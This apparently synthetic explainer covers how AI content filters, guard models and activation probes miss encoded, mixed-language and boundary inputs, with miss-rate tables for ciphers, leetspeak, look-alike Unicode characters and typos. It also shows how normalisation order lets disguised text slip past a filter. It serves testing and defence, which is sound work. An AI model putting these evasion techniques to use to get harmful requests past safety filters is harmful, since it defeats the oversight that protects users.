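# How AI content filters miss encoded, mixed-language and boundary inputs, and how to test for it

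## Content filters and the three kinds of input that escape them

A content filter is a program that labels text as acceptable or not before the text reaches a language model or the person using it. Companies that run chatbots use filters because a model trained to refuse harmful requests sometimes answers them anyway. The model that writes the answers is called the protected model.

Filters often judge a plain English sentence correctly but misjudge the same sentence in another form. An encoded input might swap the sentence's letters for others, a mixed-language input might put half of it in a second language, and a boundary input might place it at the end of a text too long for the filter to read in full.

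### How filters decide

The simplest filter is a list of forbidden words, which blocks any text containing an entry on the list. Many lists also include patterns, known as regular expressions, that match a shape of text instead of a fixed word, such as any run of digits laid out like a phone number. Microsoft lets customers of its AI service write their own lists of terms or patterns and apply them to user input and model output. It also supplies a ready-made English profanity list. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of filters and related defences, describes this approach as fast and transparent, since anyone can check which entry matched. But the filter misses anything that nobody thought to add to the list.

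A text classifier replaces the list with a small statistical model, trained on thousands of labelled examples, that returns a score for each category of harm. Google's Perspective API and the early versions of OpenAI's moderation service are of this type. OpenAI's service still returns a score for each category, along with an overall flag, according to OpenAI's *Moderations* reference page. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) identifies two limits of the older classifiers. Their categories are fixed after training, and they were not designed for long, complex chatbot conversations.

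Guard models are language models that developers have fine-tuned to act as content filters. A guard model typically receives a written policy and the text to be checked, then generates a label such as "safe" or "unsafe". Well-known examples include Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma and IBM's Granite Guardian. The Llama Guard series made up 87% of guard-model downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face as of February 2025, according to *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks* (Bassani and Sanchez, 2025), a study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. A weakness in one family of models can therefore affect many products.

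An LLM judge does the same job without special training. The operator takes a general-purpose language model, writes an instruction describing what to look for, appends the text and reads the verdict from the reply. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, used Google's Gemini models this way to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The drawback is that checking every message can double the cost of running the service if the judge is as capable as the protected model.

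Kramár and colleagues mainly studied a cheaper device, the activation probe. Before a language model processes a text, software splits it into tokens, which are often parts of words. For each token, the model computes a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that works on these numbers instead of on the text. The simplest version multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the products for each token and averages the sums over the whole text. The protected model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost nothing to the cost. The best probes performed about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro acting as judges, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) adds that probes can be harder to get past than filters that read only text, because they use the protected model's own processing of the message.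 However, they require access to the model's activations, which a company renting someone else's model usually lacks.

Operators often combine these types. In the cascade that Kramár and colleagues describe, the probe has two thresholds. Text scoring at or below the lower one passes, text scoring at or above the upper one counts as harmful, and text in between goes to an LLM judge. With about 8% of texts going to the judge, the combination made fewer errors than either part alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. Text that scores below the lower threshold never reaches the more capable judge, so if the probe gives unusual harmful text a low score, the whole system misses it.

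### Where the filter sits, and how a score becomes a verdict

A filter can check the user's message before the model answers, check the answer before the user receives it, or do both. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, a manual page for the filters in Amazon's cloud service, describes a typical order for these checks. The service checks the message first. If the message matches a rule, the service discards the model's work and returns a standard refusal. Otherwise, it checks the answer and returns it unchanged, replaces it, or masks the sensitive parts.

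Output filters differ in how much they read at once. Most of the guard models in *NExT-Guard* (2026), including Llama Guard 4 and ShieldGemma, judge a complete text. Qwen3Guard-Stream, which *AERIC* (2026) uses for comparison, checks each new token as the protected model produces it and can flag an answer before it is finished. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the question because some answers look harmless without it.

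Whatever its position, the filter usually produces a score, and somebody has to decide which scores are too high. With a guard model the score comes from the two labels it can generate. The model assigns each label a raw number, *z*, and Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FlexGuard*, turn the pair into a probability:

*p*(unsafe) = exp(*z*_unsafe) / [exp(*z*_unsafe) + exp(*z*_safe)]

The filter blocks the text if *p* is at least as large as a chosen threshold *t*. Testers can also use the model's first word as the result without calculating *p*, as *Granite Guardian* (2024) did with Llama Guard in its comparison. This is equivalent to setting *t* to one half, provided the model always generates the more likely label.

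Commercial services may offer named settings instead of a numeric threshold. In AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, the "low" setting blocks only text that the classifier rates as harmful with high confidence, "medium" also blocks medium confidence, and "high" blocks low confidence as well. Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful text but also more harmless text, so operators often start by deciding how many wrongful refusals they can tolerate. In one experiment, Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds so that the system would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats.

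Adjusting a filter's threshold cannot settle every disagreement about what counts as harmful. Ding and colleagues had annotators sort texts into five grades of severity, then scored filters under a strict, a moderate and a loose policy, choosing a new threshold for each. Even so, the guard model Qwen3Guard's F1 score on user prompts dropped 19.2% between its best and worst policy. F1 combines how much harmful text a filter catches with how often its alarms are right. A filter's error rate therefore depends on the policy as well as the filter.

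A filter can also flag content without blocking it. OpenAI offers developers a setting that returns moderation scores along with the model's answer, but the model still generates that answer as usual. The developer's own program must check the scores and withhold the answer. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025) recommends that anyone deploying a filter state whether it covers prompts, responses or both, which categories are switched on, what the threshold is and what happens after a block. Without those facts, an outsider cannot interpret a reported miss.

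### One sentence from bytes to verdict

Suppose a pizzeria runs a chatbot and has banned the word "pineapple". A customer types: "I put pineapple on pizza."

The customer's phone sends 25 bytes, each a number between 0 and 255. The pizzeria's software turns them back into 25 characters using UTF-8, the standard for nearly all text on the web. The first byte, 73, stands for "I", and the seventh, 112, stands for "p". Each character takes one byte here only because the sentence uses plain English letters and punctuation. An "é" normally takes two bytes, and a simple emoji usually takes four.

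A word-list filter then converts the characters to lower case, looks for the nine letters of "pineapple" in a row and finds them starting at the seventh character. A match scores 1 and no match scores 0, so with a threshold of 0.5 the filter blocks the message.

If the pizzeria uses a guard model instead, the text also goes through a tokeniser. This cuts it into tokens, perhaps "I", "put", "pine", "apple", "on", "pizza" and the full stop, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The guard model processes only those numbers, not the letters. If its raw scores are 2 for "unsafe" and 0 for "safe", the formula gives a 0.88 probability that the message is unsafe. The pizzeria would block the message at a threshold of 0.5 but let it through at 0.9.

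### The three families of input

An *encoded input* is text whose characters have been changed by a rule that a reader or a model can reverse. The pineapple sentence might arrive as "I put cvarnccyr on pizza", with each letter of one word moved thirteen places along the alphabet. Encoded inputs range from ciphers like this one to ordinary misspellings, and they include words with look-alike characters. The Cyrillic letter "р" looks the same on most screens as the Latin "p" but is stored as two bytes, 209 and 128, so a word containing it no longer matches the word list.

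A *mixed-language input* combines two or more languages in one message, as in "Quiero piña on my pizza, please." The toy list has no entry for "piña", so the order goes through. Linguists call this code-switching or code-mixing. Many people also write a language in a script other than its usual one, such as Bangla in Latin letters. This is called transliteration, and it often occurs in mixed-language messages.

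A *boundary input* lies at or beyond some limit of the filter. Suppose the pizzeria's filter checks only the first 200 tokens of a message. If a customer pastes in a 300-token family recipe with pineapple in the last line, the filter passes the recipe without checking that line. Another boundary occurs where software cuts a long text into chunks, since the cut may fall between "pine" and "apple". A message that is empty or too damaged to judge is also a boundary input.

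Most text of all three kinds is harmless. People mistype on their phones, bilingual families switch languages mid-sentence, programmers paste in code and error logs, and teenagers write "sooo gooood" followed by a row of emoji. *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a test of whether models refuse harmful requests, rewrites each request in twenty ways, including misspelling, slang and uncommon dialects, to capture the variety of real users' writing. A filter that treated every odd-looking message as an attack would mostly block harmless messages.

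### Measuring the errors

Two rates describe how often a filter is wrong. The *miss rate*, or false-negative rate, is the share of harmful texts in the test that the filter passes. The *false-alarm rate*, or false-positive rate, is the share of harmless texts that it flags. Neither rate means much alone, since a filter that blocks everything has a miss rate of zero.

A filter's miss rate on altered text should also be compared with its miss rate on the original text. Bassani and Sanchez first gave 15 models 100 plainly harmful requests without any changes. Llama Guard 3 8B missed one, and the larger version of ShieldGemma missed 28. If both had then missed 30 of the same requests with typing errors added, the total would have risen by 29 for Llama Guard but only two for ShieldGemma.

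The remedy is to run the same filter, with the same settings, on a *matched pair*, which is one item in its original and transformed forms. For example, "I put pineapple on pizza" and "I put cvarnccyr on pizza" are a matched pair. If the filter blocks the first and passes the second, the cipher caused the different result.

If the filter blocks both, it may have deciphered the word, or it may block anything that looks like a cipher. To find out which, the tester adds a *harmless twin*, a safe text disguised in the same way, such as "I put zhfuebbzf on pizza", where the hidden word is "mushrooms". A filter that reacts to meaning lets this text through. Bassani and Sanchez included 100 safe requests in their study for this purpose and concluded that the Granite Guardian models had learned to flag disguised keywords whether or not the request was harmful.

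### A miss, an understanding and a harmful answer

When a study reports that disguised text "works", it may mean that the filter passed a harmful text, that the protected model understood it, or that the model gave a harmful answer. A filter can easily pass a harmful text that doesn't lead to a harmful answer, because the model may not be able to make sense of a garbled request either, or may understand the request and refuse it.

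Wang and colleagues draw this distinction by counting an attack as successful only if the filter allows the exchange and the model's response is harmful. They report both the share of attacks that get past the filter and the share that end in a harmful response. Bassani and Sanchez tested filters with no protected model behind them, and for attacks they treat the miss rate as the success rate. Their figures are sound evidence about filters, but they cannot show how many of the missed requests would have produced a harmful answer.

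Other studies measure only the system's answer. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tests 17 systems on the twenty SORRY-Bench rewritings and counts how often each system fulfils the request. For the ciphers and translations, it converts the answers back into plain English before grading them. Otherwise, the grading program might classify a harmful reply in Morse code as gibberish.

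Understanding, the middle event, is a matter of degree. Cunningham and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions, first undisguised and then under two methods of disguise. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one method and to 49% with the other. Both methods scrambled the model's replies as well as the questions, so the drop reflects trouble with both reading and writing.

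A filter's miss rate can be much higher than the rate of harmful answers. For example, a filter might pass 90 of 100 harmful requests written in cipher. If the protected model deciphers 40 of those, refuses 35 and answers five, one team could correctly report a miss rate of 90%, and another could correctly report harmful answers to 5% of the requests. If the operator later installs a protected model that is better at ciphers, the second figure may rise while the filter and its miss rate stay unchanged.

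## Why a filter and the model behind it read the same text differently

Encoding makes a harmful request more likely to succeed only if the protected model can recover its meaning and the filter cannot. The filter has a fair chance of blocking a request that both can decode, and one that neither can decode passes through harmlessly.

### The condition as a set of inputs

Let *H* be the set of all texts with a harmful meaning, in any spelling, cipher or language. Let *M* be the texts whose meaning the protected model can recover, and *F* the texts whose meaning the filter can recover. The texts that matter are

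*G* = (*H* ∩ *M*) \ *F*

In words, *G* is the set of harmful texts that the model can read but the filter cannot. The protected model may still refuse to answer a text in *G*, but the filter provides no protection against it.

Suppose customers of the pizzeria that bans "pineapple" write the word in five ways: "pineapple", the misspelling "pinaepple", "рineapple" with a Cyrillic first letter, the cipher "cvarnccyr", and a row of nine asterisks. The word list matches only the first. A capable chatbot might recognise the first four, but nobody can recover the word from the asterisks. *G* therefore contains the misspelling, the look-alike and the cipher.

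Suppose the owner replaces the chatbot with a simple program that compares each topping with the menu, letter by letter. The filter still passes four of the five spellings, so its miss rate on this small test is still 80%, but *G* is empty because none of those four gets pineapple onto a pizza. The owner could also empty *G* by keeping the chatbot and giving the filter a spelling corrector, a table of look-alike characters and a decoder for this cipher. *G* would stay empty only until a customer tried a sixth spelling that the filter missed and the chatbot could read.

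The definition assumes that a filter blocks a harmful text if and only if it can read it. Real filters sometimes misjudge a text they read correctly, or block one merely because it looks odd. Testers can observe only what the filter blocks, so in practice they use the set of blocked texts instead of *F*.

### How much damaged text a model can read

The condition matters because language models can also read untidy text. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) tested how well they do this in *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation*, using GSM8K, a public collection of grade-school maths problems. They damaged the text of each problem, put an ordinary instruction in front of it and counted how often a model reached the right answer. The first version, from October 2025, covered only invisible characters, and a version from February 2026 added misspelled and shuffled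 words.

Each misspelled word had four errors: one letter deleted, one replaced, two adjacent letters swapped and a random letter inserted. Each shuffled word had all its letters put in random order. Both changes were applied only to words of three or more letters. The invisible characters were variation selectors, which normally select which version of a symbol software draws. Between one and three were inserted after every visible character. The text looks the same to a person, but the model receives up to four times as many characters.

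The table gives the share of problems that six of the models solved.

| Model | Unaltered | All eligible words shuffled | All eligible words misspelled | One invisible character per visible one | Three invisible characters per visible one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4% | 90.4% | 16.0% | 88.5% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 94.8% | 71.6% | 3.3% | 66.3% | 19.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93.6% | 35.8% | 6.9% | 10.0% | 1.1% |
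| Qwen3-32B | 95.8% | 62.2% | 5.5% | 53.6% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.2% | 14.0% | 2.0% | 18.8% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 59.0% | 0.8% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.2% |

DeepSeek-Reasoner lost only four percentage points when every longer word became an anagram, which most people would find close to unreadable. Misspelling caused a much larger drop. Zhuo and colleagues attribute the difference to lost information, since an anagram keeps all of a word's letters while deletions and replacements remove some of them.

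These figures may slightly overstate the models' ability to read altered text. The numbers in the shuffled and misspelled problems stayed intact, and they carry much of a maths problem's content. GSM8K has also been public since 2021, so a model may have seen some of the problems in training and recognised them from fragments. Even so, the results leave little doubt that some models can read heavily disguised text.

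Part of this ability depends on being able to write before answering. When problems contained one invisible character for every visible one, Qwen3-30B wrote out a cleaned-up version of the problem in 67.3% of its replies. It solved 49.6% of those problems, against 33% of the ones it answered without rewriting. Telling it to remove the noise first raised its overall accuracy from 43.4% to 66.0%, and a worked example raised it to 78.8%. A guard model whose first word is "safe" or "unsafe" can't restate a garbled message before judging it, as a chatbot can before answering.

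### Smaller filters read less

A filter has to run on every message, so operators usually choose one much smaller than the model it protects. The number in a Qwen3 model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values a model learns in training. In the table, Qwen3-32B solved 62.2% of the fully shuffled problems and Qwen3-8B solved 14.0%, so at least 48% of the problems were readable to the larger model but too hard for the smaller one. A filter that reads only as well as Qwen3-8B may therefore miss text that Qwen3-32B can understand.

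The condition predicts that *G* should be largest at an intermediate level of damage, since mild damage leaves a text readable to both models and severe damage leaves it readable to neither. Qwen3-32B led Qwen3-8B by 16 percentage points with 30% of the eligible words misspelled, but by less than four with all of them misspelled, because by then neither model could follow the text. The level at which the lead peaks depends on the type of damage. On shuffled words, it kept growing until every eligible word was an anagram.

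The 48% probably overstates the gap, though, because a filter may need only a few words to recognise a forbidden subject, whereas a model must recover nearly every quantity and relation in a maths problem to solve it. Larger models also don't always read better. With one invisible character per visible one, Llama-3.1-70B solved 10.0% of the problems, fewer than the much smaller Qwen3-8B.

### Safety training covers fewer kinds of text

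A language model first learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text, including typos, code, dozens of languages and forum posts whose writers hid film spoilers in the same thirteen-place cipher as "cvarnccyr". A model that can decipher the spoilers predicts them better, so training strengthens that ability. Developers then train the model to refuse harmful requests, using far fewer examples. If nearly all of these are plain sentences, the model gets little practice in refusing the same requests in cipher.

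In mismatched generalisation, safety behaviour does not extend to unusual text that the model can still read. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) credits Wei and colleagues (2023) with identifying this failure.

The idea originally concerned a chatbot's own refusals, but it also applies to guard models. The general model from which the guard model was fine-tuned may have been able to decipher "cvarnccyr", but if the labelled examples for fine-tuning contained no ciphers, the guard model may still label the pineapple order "safe". For practical purposes, text that the filter could read but doesn't also belongs in *G*.

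To decide how to fix a filter that misses a disguised message, a developer can ask the underlying general model to rewrite the message in plain English. If it succeeds, fine-tuning the filter on disguised examples may help, because the model can already decode the message. If it fails, the filter may need a more capable model or a separate decoder.

Zinjad, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2026) observe in *Can Typos Cause Harm?* that much safety research focuses on deliberate attacks and leaves ordinary typing errors and paraphrases underexplored.

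### Altered spelling produces unfamiliar tokens

Developers build a tokeniser's vocabulary from strings that occur often in its training text. A common word therefore gets one or two tokens, and the model has seen those tokens in thousands of contexts. "Pineapple" might become "pine" and "apple", both strongly associated with plants and food. The misspelling "pinaepple" might become "pin", "ae", "pp" and "le", which have no such association, so the model has to work out the word from their combination.

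*perturber* (2026), a program that alters text for testing, includes short explanations of why each alteration causes trouble. Typing errors split common words into unusual pieces. Accented letters turn familiar words into rarer tokens, and look-alike letters produce entirely different ones. Swapping "their" and "there" instead leaves an ordinary word in the text, and the model may treat the wrong word as the intended one.

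Typing errors can make a small model much less accurate. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), Qwen3.5-9B solved 84.5% of unaltered GSM8K problems. At the study's main severity setting, it solved 70.6% with simulated keyboard slips and 56.9% with swapped letters. It still solved 84.0% when filler words were added, so the drops were not caused by added length.

But unfamiliar tokens explain only part of such losses. Zhuo and colleagues isolated their effect by keeping the spelling correct and forcing the tokeniser to treat every character as a separate token. Qwen3-30B's score fell only from 94.1% to 91.4%, and Llama-3.1-70B's from 93.6% to 88.3%. Cutting each word at a random point lowered both models' scores by less than one percentage point.

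Accuracy fell much further when noise and content shared a token. When the researchers inserted a visible "A" after every character, Qwen3-30B's accuracy dropped to 3.2%. The tokeniser had often merged the extra "A" with a neighbouring letter, so the model could not ignore it. The unusually severe drop disappeared when the researchers forced every character into its own token. For models of this size, fragmentation alone reduces accuracy modestly, but the loss becomes serious when letters are also missing or mixed with noise. Zhuo and colleagues found that smaller models handled single-character tokens less well, which suggests that fragmentation affects small filters more.

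### One appearance, many character sequences

Unlike misspellings, some differences between texts are invisible because they exist only in how a computer stores the characters. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character, allows the "ñ" in "jalapeño" to be stored as a single character or as a plain "n" followed by a separate tilde, displayed above it. In UTF-8, the first version takes two bytes and the second takes three. A word list that contains only one version does not match the other.

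Normalisation converts such variants into one standard form. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines four forms. For each, software first splits characters into their parts, so that "ñ" becomes "n" and a tilde, and puts any stacked accents in a fixed order. The form called NFD stops there, while NFC recombines the parts into single characters where the standard allows it. Both forms merge only *canonical equivalents*, sequences that represent the same character and should always look the same.

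The other two forms, NFKD and NFKC, also merge *compatibility equivalents*, which represent the same character but may look different. They turn the joined "ﬁ" into "f" and "i", a circled 1 into a plain 1, and the wide Latin letters common in East Asian text into ordinary ones. The Unicode Consortium warns against applying these two forms blindly, because they can remove distinctions that affect meaning. For example, NFKC turns "1¼ cups" into "11⁄4 cups".

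None of the four forms merges a Cyrillic "р" with a Latin "p", because they are different letters that look alike. A second standard, the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026), covers such pairs, which it calls confusables. Its data file maps about 6,565 characters to look-alikes, according to paultendo's *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*. To compare two strings, software converts each into a *skeleton* by splitting up accented characters, dropping invisible ones and replacing look-alikes with a single representative. If the skeletons match, the strings are confusable.

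The following table compares altered words with their ordinary spellings.

| Altered word | NFC | NFKC | Skeleton comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| "jalapeño" with a separate tilde | merges | merges | merges |
| "ﬁg" with joined letters | leaves apart | merges | merges |
| "рineapple" with a Cyrillic "р" | leaves apart | leaves apart | merges |
| "pineapple" with an invisible space inside | leaves apart | leaves apart | merges |
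| "pinaepple" | leaves apart | leaves apart | leaves apart |
| "cvarnccyr" | leaves apart | leaves apart | leaves apart |

Skeletons are suitable only for comparison, although they look like the most thorough choice. The data file replaces "m" with "rn", which looks similar in many typefaces, so "mushrooms" has the skeleton "rnushroorns". A filter that converted customers' messages but not its own word list would miss "mushrooms" even when it was spelled normally. If the filter converted both, "bum" and "burn" would have the same skeleton, so a pizzeria that banned "bum" as an insult would also block "Please don't burn the crust." Documentation on MetaCPAN, a library of Perl software, warns that skeletons are not meant for display, storage or transmission.

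The Unicode Consortium designed the confusables standard for identifiers, such as web addresses, where a person may confuse two names that a computer easily tells apart. A filter has the opposite problem, because it treats two spellings as different when the reader sees one word. It must also handle whole sentences in many languages, so it cannot simply delete every invisible character. For example, deleting the invisible non-joiner from the Persian word for "a letter" changes its meaning to "names of".

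Combining the two standards also takes care because, as paultendo found, they disagree about 31 characters. For example, NFKC turns the long "ſ" of old books into "s", while the confusables file pairs it with "f". The old spelling "ſauſage" therefore becomes "sausage" or "faufage", depending on which conversion comes first.

The order of checking and converting matters even more. Suppose the pizzeria's filter checks each message as it arrives, and a later program applies NFKC before passing the message to the chatbot. A customer whose keyboard is in a Japanese input mode types "ｐｉｎｅａｐｐｌｅ" in wide letters. The filter finds no match, the later program converts the letters, and the chatbot receives the exact word on the list. Neither program has malfunctioned, but the filter checked a different text from the one the chatbot received.

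A filter that normalises text first avoids this gap only if it passes on the normalised version. If it forwards the original instead, it may check "11⁄4 cups" while the chatbot receives "1¼ cups". The Unicode Consortium notes that joining two normalised strings does not always produce a normalised string, because an accent at the start of the second may belong to the letter at the end of the first. Software that assembles a message from normalised pieces therefore needs to normalise the whole message again.

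### Languages with unequal amounts of text

Training data contains far more English than Bangla. Tokenisers usually have fewer whole-word tokens for a language with little training text, so they tend to cut its words into more pieces. Those pieces also appear in fewer training sentences, so the model gets less training in combining them. The Bangla word for pineapple, "আনারস", has five characters of three bytes each, and in Latin letters it might arrive as "anaros" or "anarosh", since people who transliterate tend to spell by ear.

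Labelled safety examples may be even scarcer. Developers can collect harmful and harmless messages in English from many sources, but in a low-resource language they may have to rely on translations. Translations rarely contain the slang, spelling habits or mid-sentence language switches of real conversation. A guard model can therefore perform well on formal Bangla but poorly on the messages Bangla speakers write to chatbots.

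Under this condition, the gap should be largest in languages that the model learned well in general training but that hardly appear in the filter's labelled examples. These are not necessarily the rarest languages, because the protected model also handles those less well, and text it cannot process is outside *G*. As general models improve in a language, *G* can grow even if nobody changes the filter.

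### When the filter is as capable as the model

If filters missed inputs only because they read less well than the protected model, an operator could fix the problem by using a second copy of that model as the filter. *F* would then equal *M*, and *G* would be empty. More realistically, a filter about as capable as the protected model should miss far less than a small one.

*SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial test with Chinese text. Twelve large general-purpose models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, judged messages in their original form and again after the researchers had split characters into their visible components or replaced components with similar-looking symbols from other scripts. The altered characters were still easy for people to read. Two annotators who saw them without context identified 99.13% correctly.

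The models nevertheless kept only 75.7% of the decisions they had made correctly on the original messages. Their miss rate rose by 6.1 percentage points and their false-alarm rate by 4.7. The disguise made the models less consistent as well as less accurate. They lost nearly a quarter of their correct decisions, but overall accuracy fell by only 5.0 points, so many other decisions must have changed from wrong to right.

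Wang and colleagues asked each model to transcribe the visible text, state the intended message and then give a verdict, and a program recorded the first step that went wrong. Depending on how closely a transcription had to match, 16.7% to 33.8% of responses failed at transcribing the text and another 9.6% to 14.6% at stating the message. In 26.5% to 38.9% of responses, the model stated the message well enough but still gave the wrong verdict. The disguise cannot explain all of these wrong verdicts, because the models agreed with the reference labels on only about 65% of the original messages in a smaller, balanced part of the test.

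These results are evidence against the idea that capability alone closes the gap. They do not show how much capability helps, because the comparison did not include a small guard model's miss rate on the same disguised texts. The errors in judgement are also consistent with mismatched generalisation, in which a model can read a text without applying the right rule to it.

An activation probe comes closest of any filter to matching the protected model's reading ability, because it works on that model's own activations. The theory predicts that a probe will miss few requests because of a difference in size between filter and model. But a probe trained only on plain sentences could still give a low score to an enciphered request that the model has understood.

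We cannot tell from theory alone how often each cause operates in practice. A mistyped Bangla message in Latin letters may defeat a filter because the filter is small, because its labelled examples contained no such text, because the tokens are unfamiliar, or through some mixture of these, and the verdict is "safe" in every case. Even the step-by-step record in *SinoGlyphBench* only locates and categorises errors in what the models wrote, without identifying their causes inside the models. To separate the causes, an experimenter has to change one property of the text or the filter at a time.

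## Controlled experiments on misspelled, disguised and enciphered text

In a November 2025 study, Bassani and Sanchez gave 15 models the same 100 harmful and 100 harmless English prompts, first as written and then in 14 altered forms, each changed in only one way. They also rewrote the harmful prompts in veiled language.

The harmful prompts came from SimpleSafetyTests, a public collection of plainly dangerous requests. Thirteen of the models were guard models with between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters. For the rest, Bassani and Sanchez used Mistral-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, as an LLM judge, once with each of two instructions.

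For the typing errors, a program picked out each prompt's keywords, and the researchers put one error into every keyword. They made one version for each type of error (deleting, inserting or replacing a letter, or swapping two adjacent letters) and a fifth that mixed the types. New letters came from neighbouring keys on a US keyboard, so "pineapple" might become "pinespple".

Six disguises also changed only the keywords. "Pineapple" might lose its vowels ("pnppl"), be split in two ("pinea pple") or have letters replaced with similar-looking digits, as in leetspeak ("p1n34ppl3"). The others put full stops or spaces between the letters, or reversed two syllables.

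The three ciphers changed every letter of a message. The first was ROT13, which shifts each letter thirteen places in the alphabet, so "pineapple" became "cvarnccyr". The second was Morse code, and the third replaced each letter with its Unicode number, so "pizza" became 112, 105, 122, 122, 97.

Veiled language keeps normal spelling but avoids naming the subject, as in "Could you add some of that spiky yellow fruit?" Bassani and Sanchez wrote these versions by hand because automatic methods often changed the meaning.

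The table gives each model's miss rate, followed by its false-alarm rate. With 100 prompts in each set, the percentages are also counts.

| Change to the prompt | Llama Guard 3 8B | Granite Guardian 3 2B | Granite Guardian 3 8B | ShieldGemma 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% / 0% | 1% / 3% | 0% / 1% | 28% / 0% |
| One letter replaced per keyword | 13% / 2% | 0% / 62% | 1% / 27% | 43% / 0% |
| Spaces between keyword letters | 3% / 0% | 0% / 21% | 0% / 1% | 27% / 0% |
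| Vowels removed from keywords | 22% / 2% | 0% / 91% | 1% / 59% | 55% / 0% |
| Leetspeak keywords | 10% / 21% | 0% / 99% | 0% / 92% | 41% / 3% |
| ROT13 | 74% / 3% | 43% / 29% | 4% / 95% | 100% / 0% |
| Morse code | 100% / 0% | 0% / 100% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| Unicode numbers | 71% / 48% | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% | 100% / 0% |
| Veiled language | 32% / not tested | 3% / not tested | 7% / not tested | 49% / not tested |

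### Typing errors and disguised keywords

Putting one wrong letter in each keyword raised Llama Guard 3 8B's miss rate from 1% to 13%. Removing the vowels raised it to 22%. If a request counts as missed when any of the six disguises gets it past the filter, the rate is 32%.

Across the 11 models outside the Granite Guardian family, typing errors that inserted a letter raised the miss rate by an average of 6 percentage points, those that deleted one by 13, and those that replaced one or swapped two by 17 each. Swapping letters removes none of them but raised the miss rate as much as replacing one, so lost information cannot fully explain the effect on small guard models. It did explain much of the difference between shuffled and misspelled words in the maths tests by Zhuo and colleagues.

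Using a larger model did not reliably prevent misses either. With one letter replaced, the 1B version of Llama Guard 3 missed 23% of the harmful prompts and the 8B version missed 13%. The 2B version of ShieldGemma missed 42% and the 9B version missed 43%.

Models also differed in which disguises raised their miss rates. ShieldGemma 9B did no worse on text with spaces between the letters than on plain text. The same spacing raised the miss rates of the three entries based on Mistral 7B by 19 to 38 percentage points, which suggests that a guard model inherits some of its weaknesses from the general model it is built on.

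None of the four Granite Guardian models missed more than 4% of the harmful prompts under any single typing error or keyword disguise. But Granite Guardian 3 2B also flagged 62 of the 100 harmless prompts when one letter per keyword was wrong, and 91 when the vowels were missing. The other three flagged between 7 and 27 harmless prompts, depending on the typing error. All four flagged at least 92 in leetspeak, so they were reacting largely to the form of the text.

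Bassani and Sanchez acknowledge that few people have a reason to disguise a harmless request, but warn that flagging text because it isn't well-formed English may have unintended consequences. The typing errors illustrate this problem more clearly than the disguises do, since anyone can mistype a harmless question.

Newer guard models show both problems in milder form. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) tested 15 guard models on Russian requests in plain and altered versions. The alterations included inserted symbols, random capitals, transliteration into Latin letters, informal rewriting and text typed with the keyboard set to the wrong language. With an English layout, for example, "ананас" (pineapple) comes out as "fyfyfc".

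| Guard model | Miss rate, plain | Miss rate, altered | False-alarm rate, plain | False-alarm rate, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 0.6B | 14% | 21% | 7% | 12% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B | 8% | 15% | 3% | 5% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 43% | 38% | 2% | 8% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 38% | 16% | 7% | 24% |
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro 0.6B | 5% | 13% | 2% | 13% |

Altering the harmful requests cut the number that Llama Guard 4 missed by more than half. Making a request harder to read should not help a filter that judges its meaning, so the model was probably reacting to the odd form of the text, as the Granite models did. Its higher false-alarm rate supports this explanation.

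The two miss rates in each row come from the same 345 harmful requests, but the two false-alarm rates come from different sets of harmless ones, because the researchers altered only 450 of the 4,234 harmless requests in the plain test. In a separate run on those 450, HiveTraceGuard-Pro's false-alarm rate rose from 5.3% before alteration to 13.9% after, a smaller rise than the table suggests. Oblakov and colleagues also wrote the test and used it while developing HiveTraceGuard-Pro, so the results may make their own model look better than it is.

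Researchers tried to improve HiveTraceGuard-Pro with six rounds of additional training data. The number of disguised harmful requests the model caught and the number of disguised harmless ones it flagged tended to rise and fall together. Every version had 0.6 billion parameters, so the experiment cannot show whether the cause was the data or the model's size.

### Ciphers

No model in the Joint Research Centre study could distinguish harmful Morse code from harmless Morse code. Twelve of the 15 models let through at least 99 of the 100 harmful messages. The other three, including Granite Guardian 3 2B, blocked most or all of the harmful messages but also at least 94 of the harmless ones.

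The models split in much the same way on messages written as Unicode numbers. Six let every harmful message through, and another six flagged nearly everything regardless of content. Llama Guard 3 8B fell between these groups, flagging only 29 of the harmful messages and 48 of the harmless ones. Its 71% miss rate alone could wrongly suggest that it understood the harmful messages it flagged.

Nine models each missed at least 86 of the harmful prompts enciphered in ROT13. Granite Guardian 3 8B missed only four, but it also flagged 95 of the matching harmless prompts, so its low miss count is misleading on its own. It does not flag all unreadable text, since it passed every harmless message in Morse code. It may have learned to associate some formats with harm and not others.

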